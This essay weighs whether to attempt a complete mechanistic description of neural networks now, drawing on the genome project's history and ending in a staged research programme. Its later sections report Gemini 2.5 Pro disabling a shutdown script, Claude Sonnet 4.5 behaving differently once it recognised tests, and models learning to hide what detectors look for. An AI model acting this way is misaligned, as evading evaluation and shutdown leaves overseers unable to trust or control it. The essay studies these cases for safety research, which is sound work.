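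Chanin then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The genome laboratories could tell whether a new enzyme or machine had lowered the cost of a finished nucleotide, but someone who makes a small improvement to an autoencoder may have no way to tell.

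### Attribution graphs

Anthropic introduced the current method of making attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* and tested it there on an 18-layer language model. It also applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results include some of the best evidence for decomposition. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before it started the second line. Suppressing one of these features made the model end the line with a different rhyme.

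Anthropic's researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. The figure is only a rough indication, because the researchers decided what counted as satisfying and did not choose the prompts at random. Even the successful graphs captured a small part of what the model was doing.

The graphs also depend heavily on corrections for the cross-layer transcoder's errors. Without these corrections, Anthropic's replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Researchers also copy the attention patterns and the factors that scale the activations from the original model's run, so the graphs explain neither, though for some prompts the main question is why the model attended to one word and not another.

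A graph for one prompt is also little help in understanding how the model handles the next. The weights fix the connections between features, so in principle a researcher could list them once for the whole model. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that these general connections are so noisy that researchers have to make a new graph for every prompt. Researchers at five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Some of that later work traces how attention patterns arise, but the explanations often involve many attention heads and are hard to read.

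### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to express a network's weights as a sum of simple components. For any one input, only a few components should matter, and those few should be enough to produce the network's output. Because the components are pieces of the actual weights, they cannot perform a calculation that the original network could not.

Two methods for decomposing a network's parameters appeared in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimated how much each component contributed to an output and trained the network to work with only the largest contributors. Each component was as large as the entire network, so a thousand components needed a thousand times the network's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition used much smaller pieces and tested which ones mattered by randomly weakening the others. Researchers used both methods mainly on toy models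 whose workings they already knew, and later tried the stochastic method on one layer of GPT-2 small and on a small model trained on children's stories.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who include the inventors of both methods, published a successor in April 2026. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures how strongly the pattern V is present in the activations and adds that amount of the direction U to the output. A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent for each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, so an essential subcomponent stays at full strength and an unneeded one can take any strength from zero to full. The output should stay the same for every permitted m.

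Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every training example, with each one reproducing the right output on that example alone. The result would fit perfectly, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to the network's own calculation. The requirement prevents this because components that are supposed to be unimportant may be switched on at any time, and thousands of such components would then interfere with each other and spoil the output.

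There are too many combinations to try them all, so the stochastic method tried random ones. The 2026 method also searches for the combination that does the most damage and trains the subcomponents to withstand it. A further penalty discourages subcomponents from being active often, since one subcomponent could otherwise do two unrelated jobs.

The network in the test had four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 main matrices into as many as 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. An average token needed 205 of them. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is the best evidence so far that the number of parts a method finds can depend on the network rather than on how many the researchers allow.

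The subcomponents reproduce the network's behaviour less well. The original network's prediction loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent at full strength, the loss was 2.72, which mostly shows that the subcomponents add up to the original network. With only the important ones, the loss was 2.94 to 3.02, so the network's probability for the correct next token was typically 21 to 27 percent lower. By the measure used for GPT-4, this recovers 8 to 12 percent of the training compute, though for all the main matrices at once instead of a single layer.

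The guarantee against harmful combinations is also weak. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original when a search adjusted only the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The difference (the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions) was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some sets of these subcomponents can therefore change the output completely. The researchers argue that perfect resistance is too much to ask, because enough searching can always add up tiny irrelevant effects. They have no satisfying answer for how much resistance is enough.

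In one example, the researchers looked for the subcomponents the network needs to close an angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. Fourteen were enough when all the others were switched off, but those 14 failed completely when a search could switch the others back on. For a similar prediction one step earlier in the expression, a set that still worked under the search had 162 subcomponents.

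The method can handle attention, which attribution graphs largely leave out. The researchers found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent words across several attention heads, and removing one of them sharply reduced that attention. They also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

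Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who invented the method. They report that their parts balanced accuracy and simplicity better than transcoders did, but had no clear advantage when they trained both for the same goal. The evidence is also limited by scale, since a network with 70 billion weights is about a thousand times as large as the one they decomposed.

### Networks built to be easier to read

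Another approach is to train a different kind of network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed limit. What remained of a sparse network was about one-sixteenth the size of what remained of an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

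The smallest examples are easy to follow. To close a string of text in Python, the model must repeat the kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the sparse network detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Understanding each of three such circuits took roughly a day of a researcher's work, and the team had chosen these three because they looked simple.

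Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. They have instead tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. When they changed which kind of quotation mark the sparse network represented and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network also switched marks. A second example worked less well.

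A circuit for one task does not show what its weights do on other inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on all kinds of text. They removed a weight, found the places where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. Then they put the weight back only in the places the program picked out. The program passed if this restored at least 75 percent of the lost accuracy, and if putting the weight back only in the other places restored no more than 25 percent.

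| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (OpenAI) | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. But even in OpenAI's network, 85 percent of the nonzero weights sampled had no reliable short description, so the tidy circuits are not typical of the whole network. Some of those weights have almost no effect, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter had a reliable short description. The test for these descriptions also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

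In Pythia, an ordinary network, the share of weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted as understandable fell from 12 to 0.4 percent when they tested the descriptions on new text, rather than only on the text that had suggested them. Other studies that skip this test may greatly overstate how many weights are understandable.

### How to check a decomposition

The genome committee wanted laboratories to check a sequence with a different kind of experiment from the one that produced it. By that standard, reconstruction is a weak check on an autoencoder, because the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct its input. Testing whether its dictionary entries can be described automatically is a more independent check, but entries from random networks pass it too.

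*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides simulated activations made from known features and measures how closely a dictionary's directions match those features. Chanin used it to test the benchmarks themselves, and found that one of them gave lower scores to better autoencoders at some settings. These simulations assume that activations are sums of feature directions, so they can show that a method fails when the assumption is true, but not whether it is true of a real language model.

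Experiments on the original network are better evidence. Gao and colleagues deleted only the few nodes in each circuit, and the network could no longer do the task well. When they instead kept the circuit and fixed every other node at its average value, the network still succeeded. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect. Fixing most nodes at their averages puts the network in an unusual state, and the circuit might work differently when the rest of the network is running.

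The most convincing way to check an explanation is to use it to predict something new. One of the sparse circuits determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the circuit and the complete network made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The experiment could easily have proved the explanation wrong, and it did not depend on how the researchers had found the circuit, but it concerns only one simple behaviour.

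Agreement between unrelated methods would be another good test. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with transcoders, but they scored each method separately on accuracy, simplicity and how coherent its parts looked. Testing whether both methods find the same parts in the same network would be closer to the committee's check.

None of these studies uses an agreed error rate like the committee's one wrong nucleotide in a thousand. Each team sets its own standard, such as a cosine of 0.8 with a true feature, 75 percent of a weight's effect, or a certain loss on a task. A single rate would also be hard to define. Researchers can check a sequence one position at a time, but a dictionary can miss a feature, contain an entry the network doesn't use, or describe a real feature wrongly. They can count missed features only in simulations, where they know the true features. The three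 worst designs in those simulations missed more than 90 percent.

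## Whether complete description should wait for better methods

The genome committee could put off sequencing in 1988 because a workable method already existed and was only too expensive. No one can yet produce an accurate description of a large neural network, however much they spend, so the case for waiting looks stronger. But the committee also expected sequencing to improve and thought a delay would do little harm, and both assumptions are harder to defend for neural networks.

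### Four positions on strategy

Four documents from 2025 set out the main positions on strategy. None proposes starting a complete description of a large model now.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat decomposition, or splitting a network into parts, as a central unsolved problem. They describe it as the first of three steps, followed by proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. They think researchers need a clearer idea of what a feature is, which might come from theories of why networks do well on inputs outside their training data. Such a theory might also show how to train networks that are already divided into parts.

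Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete description but has stopped. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, called that goal "one bet among several". The team now picks a concrete safety problem, finds a task on today's models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It advises researchers exploring without such a task to stop after about two weeks and look for one. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, explained the change in a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

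A few days later, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse networks, defended full understanding as the long-term aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Speaking for himself and not his team, he argued that developers often can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming against them, but might be able to tell from its mechanisms. He also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

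The fourth position is to release large collections of features for other people to use. Nanda's team did this in December 2025 with dictionaries for ten Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the dictionaries have more than 1 trillion weights in total, compared with about 89 billion for the ten models. Although the team has moved away from dictionaries in its own research, it writes in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it hopes others will find these useful.

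The camps overlap. Nanda co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, the DeepMind post and the Gemma Scope 2 paper, and he commented on a draft of Gao's post. The disagreement is mostly about how to allocate additional researchers and funding.

### Accuracy before cost

In 1988 a careful worker could read DNA with about one error in a thousand, so with enough money researchers could have sequenced the whole genome at that standard. Money can't yet buy a comparably accurate description of a whole neural network. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's performance fell by 10 percent when they had trained the autoencoder on text from one task, and by 40 percent when they had used general text. A larger dictionary of features reduces the error, but at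 the extreme it would become a lookup table with one entry for every input.

Gao answers that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLPs. The sparse networks do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these are single behaviours in networks trained to be readable, and Gao also writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. A complete description is therefore out of reach today, as it was in 1988, but for a more basic reason.

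One commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could ever understand a network completely, because a capable network contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant part for each question doesn't solve this, because a person can't be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it.

This is a good reason to doubt that a complete description would give us certainty, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would be useful as a reference. Nobody can hold the genome in mind either. The National Research Council committee estimated that printing it would take nearly a million pages, but biologists use it by looking up one gene at a time. The argument applies more strongly to safety audits, where the important part may be one that nobody thought to look up.

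### Will the methods improve?

The Google DeepMind team says it was hard to work without a measure of progress like the price of sequencing a nucleotide. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. But it couldn't say how small the error had to be, or how much a given reduction mattered. The team now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks.

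Some results are encouraging. Larger autoencoders recover some of what smaller ones miss, so at least part of the reconstruction error is content that a better method could capture. Sharkey and colleagues add that much of the error can be predicted from the original activations, which suggests that it is systematic rather than random. Parameter decomposition has also found a fairly stable number of parts in one small network. But DeepMind's team sees no sign that the reconstruction error is going away.

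Researchers also disagree about where to look for better methods. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, suggests two responses to the limits of autoencoders. Researchers could rethink the basis in which they describe a network's activations, or they could let people question and edit models in ordinary language. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says that DeepMind and Gao each miss something, but agrees with DeepMind that research has to start from actual behaviour and data.

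Experts in 1988 disagreed about sequencing technology too, and it improved anyway, mostly through refinements to the oldest approach. However, all of their methods produced the same kind of result, so a nucleotide read by a new machine could replace one read from a gel. Interpretability methods produce results that are not interchangeable, such as a dictionary entry, a component of the weights or an answer in plain English. Better methods are likely, but nobody can say how fast they will arrive, and nobody can apply the astronomers' rule for when to stop waiting.

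### Paying for better methods

Cheaper computing will by itself lower the cost of training a dictionary of a given size, but working out what the parts of a network are will need its own funding, as sequencing did.

The DeepMind team gives high priority to better methods. It wants researchers to start with a task on which the standard methods have failed, find out why, and then test the new method against the old ones. Gao is more concerned about incentives. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier one, so few people want to write a paper about it. Gao wants the field to value rigour more, and a funder could help by paying specifically for results on stricter tests.

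Requiring a practical purpose in advance may also drive away the best ideas. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. DeepMind's team concedes that the objection might be right and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The history of sequencing supports both sides. Tabor and Richardson improved an enzyme for a clear practical purpose, but the first heat-resistant enzymes of this kind came from a bacterium that biologists found in hot springs while studying something else.

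The sharpest disagreement is over whether to run pilots on small models. DeepMind's team leaves tiny language models out of the settings it recommends, because a researcher can easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share. Gao wants an "interpretable GPT-1", a readable counterpart of OpenAI's first GPT model, and expects researchers to learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. A commenter would start even smaller, fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

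The genome project needed pilots first on the worm and then on human DNA. By the same reasoning, researchers should describe a small network completely and also try the method on a narrow part of a large one. Gao suggests doing the second by linking a sparse model to an existing model on a limited range of inputs.

### What partial results are good for

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests of whether the model would act against its developers' intentions. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

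DeepMind's team uses this as its main example of what partial understanding can do. The best direction came from comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team considers it possible but unlikely that the subtracted direction also contains concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal.

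In another case, DeepMind's researchers investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior without looking inside the model. It was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the work was finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

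These cases support the premise that partial results are useful, but they mostly favour tools that need few resources over large dictionaries. Christopher Potts of Stanford gives examples of a different kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of explaining image classifiers to build a better classifier. The summary of Nanda's 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be a real help alongside other safeguards, although it would still miss about one concept in five on any one occasion.

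The case for releasing dictionaries is that researchers can share them. The genome committee expected an ordered clone collection to pay for itself quickly, because each laboratory would otherwise have to search for its own clones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that a full set of good autoencoders costs much more than probes or steering, which was the method used on Sonnet. If many groups need such a set, it makes sense for a single company to train it, though this saves money only if those groups would otherwise have trained their own.

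*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, warns that useful partial results can crowd out understanding. It argues that interpretability methods take extra work but have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. DeepMind's team answers that a task can test understanding directly, as Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective did.

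That reply is only partly convincing, because such a task tests for the kind of goal that someone thought to plant. The Sonnet work didn't begin with a task either. By DeepMind's account, Anthropic's researchers first wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and they treat objective tasks mainly as a final check.

### The cost of waiting

A delay in sequencing the genome hurt some patients, but the sequence would be just as accurate and nearly as useful a few years later. Safety decisions have deadlines, so if a company has to decide in March whether to release a model, a description finished in September can't affect the decision. The Google DeepMind team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be useful by then. Goodfire is confident that researchers can build the tools they need, but leaves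 open whether they will do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

Despite this urgency, researchers would lose little by putting off a complete description, because starting one today would produce a very large and unreliable dictionary. They would lose much more by putting off probes, audits and steering, which they can already use on the models that companies are about to release.

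The main risk of waiting is that better methods will come too late. One commenter on Gao's post would call a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Research would have to go two to five times as fast to make ten years of progress in two to five years. If it doesn't, waiting for better methods will mean having no complete description of the first dangerous systems.

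DeepMind's team accepts that risk because it thinks AGI can go well without a near-complete description. Gao doubts that simpler methods will last. One reason, according to a commenter, is that developers who use a detector to train a model reward the model for hiding whatever the detector is meant to find. The commenter thinks a full mechanistic account would be harder to evade. That is plausible, but nobody has such an account to test.

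Even DeepMind's team recommends waiting in some cases. The team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But it doesn't know what those models will look like, so it would rather study them when they are closer to being built. That is a good reason to delay any work whose results probably won't apply to later models.

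### Networks change and genomes don't

The committee called human DNA "remarkably stable" and promised "a permanent base of knowledge" about all human beings. AI models, by contrast, are replaced quickly. By Epoch AI's count in 2026, the leading model had changed about every seven weeks since 2024. Any one company replaces its models more slowly than that, because the lead passes among several companies, but a network can still be replaced before anyone has finished describing it.

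Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and its dictionaries followed nine months later. If a model is in use for a year, a description that takes nine months is useful for the remaining three. Producing the description in half the time would make it useful for seven and a half months, two and a half times as long. A faster method would have produced the genome sequence sooner, but it would have added little to the centuries during which people can use it. Speed therefore matters more for networks, which strengthens the case for improving the methods first.

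Researchers can reuse some of the work when the model changes. McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the original versions' dictionaries further on conversations. Earlier work at DeepMind had suggested that most entries would carry over. But the dictionaries for the original versions were trained from random weights, so a new generation of models can still require new dictionaries made from scratch.

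Describing large models would take much less work if similar networks developed similar circuits, and testing whether they do would be a good use of a pilot. Sawant and Krejčí go too far in writing that efforts to understand large models would be practically doomed otherwise, because a sufficiently efficient method could describe every new model from scratch.

Developers can also change a network to make it easier to describe. Biologists had to work with human DNA as it was, although they could choose a convenient cell line. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that training a network to be readable could take fewer resources overall than training an ordinary one and then decomposing it. Adjusting an existing network might take fewer still. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes a more ambitious plan to use interpretability to guide training itself.

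So far, networks trained to have readable activations have usually performed worse, and superposition has returned. DeepMind's team sees no sign that readable networks will become cheap enough to replace the best models. If they do become cheap enough, much of the money spent on describing ordinary networks will have been wasted, as it was on many of the early clone maps. A network trained for a high readability score may also learn to raise the score without becoming easier to understand, a problem that sequencing doesn't have because DNA doesn't adapt to the machine that reads it.

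Automated researchers are another reason to put off most of the work. AI systems can already write descriptions of dictionary entries, and they may soon do so at very little cost. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that fully automating today's procedures would not give satisfactory explanations, because the parts being described would still be the wrong ones. AI systems could also help invent better methods, but they would need reliable tests, because automating research with bad tests would produce bad results faster. Tests are therefore one of the best things to fund now.

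### A staged programme

A programme that followed the example of the 1988 plan would put off the complete description of large models and start several smaller jobs at once. The numbers below are illustrative, but a funder would need figures like these.

The first job is to make partial maps for immediate use. A shared store would hold probes, steering directions and dictionaries for the open models that researchers use most, and its staff would update them when a developer releases a new version of a model. Every few months, the staff would compare each tool with simpler methods on real audits and drop the tools that nobody needs.

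Alongside this, at least two teams would each try to describe the same small network completely. The four-layer network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is a good candidate. It has about 10,000 parts in use. Gao's team took about a day to understand one simple sparse circuit. If each part also took a day, describing the whole network would take about 43 worker-years, or $9 million at $200,000 per worker-year. If the work grew in proportion to the network's size, a network with 70 billion weights, about 1,000 times as large, would take about 45,000 worker-years and $9 billion. Two fivefold improvements would reduce that to 1,800 worker-years and $360 million.

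Under Olson's rule, grants for new methods would require the prospect of a five- to tenfold gain on a stated measure. One such measure is the computing that sparse networks need, which is now 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary networks of equal ability need. Another is the share of weights with a reliable short description, which a fivefold gain would raise from 15 to 75 percent in OpenAI's sparse network.

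A separate group would check the results by choosing parts at random and testing their descriptions on text that the original team had never seen. If a share p of the descriptions is wrong, the chance of finding no wrong ones in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are wrong, the checkers would need about 300 tests without a failure. For the committee's standard of one error in a thousand, they would need about 3,000.

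Random checks cannot reveal parts that are missing from the description. To test for missing parts, the checkers would train a few known mechanisms into a copy of the network, give the copy to the team without saying what they had added, and count how many of those mechanisms the team found.

The programme would move on to a large model only when a method met all of these conditions:

- Two teams working separately find mostly the same parts.
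- A network rebuilt from the description predicts text as well as the original did after 90 percent of its training. The best results so far are around 10 percent.
- The description would cost less than a tenth as much as training the model, and would be ready within the first quarter of the model's expected time in use.

An outside board would publish a decision every two years, even if it decided to keep waiting. If two reviews in a row found no fivefold gain, the board would close the pilot and keep the partial maps, much as the Office of Technology Assessment was prepared to do with the genome.

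### What each camp would object to

Sharkey and colleagues would probably say that the programme requires measurable gains too early. A better theory of features might not improve any score for years and still be what the field most needs. They could also object to paying for a complete description, even of a small network, before anyone knows what its parts are. A funder could meet the first objection by exempting some funding for theory from the fivefold rule. The second is harder to answer, although having two teams describe the same network would at least show whether they had found the same parts.

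DeepMind's team would welcome the partial maps and the comparisons with simpler methods. It would object most to the small network, which it would consider too unlike a modern model, and to a condition based on how well a rebuilt network predicts text. The team wants ambitious work judged on practical tasks, not by its reconstruction error. The board could add such a task to its conditions, for example finding a hidden goal that simpler methods had missed. Members of the same team made Gemma Scope 2, and they could add that keeping dictionaries up to date for every popular model would take money and computing they have already decided to spend elsewhere.

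Gao would probably like the pilot and the strict checks, but he expects researchers to find flaws in every test and replace it. A threshold fixed today could lead the board to reward the wrong method in five years, so the board would need the power to change its tests, though not in the middle of a review. Gao might also ask why the pilot should use an ordinary network when a sparse one would be easier to describe. Using one of each would address his objection and show how much the sparse training had helped.

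He would have more reason to worry about the budget. Users of partial maps will ask for more every year, while a complete description of a small network has almost no users. Congress underfunded the genome project's technology in its early years, when there was much less pressure for immediate results. The funder would therefore have to fix in advance what share of the budget goes to the pilot and the new methods.
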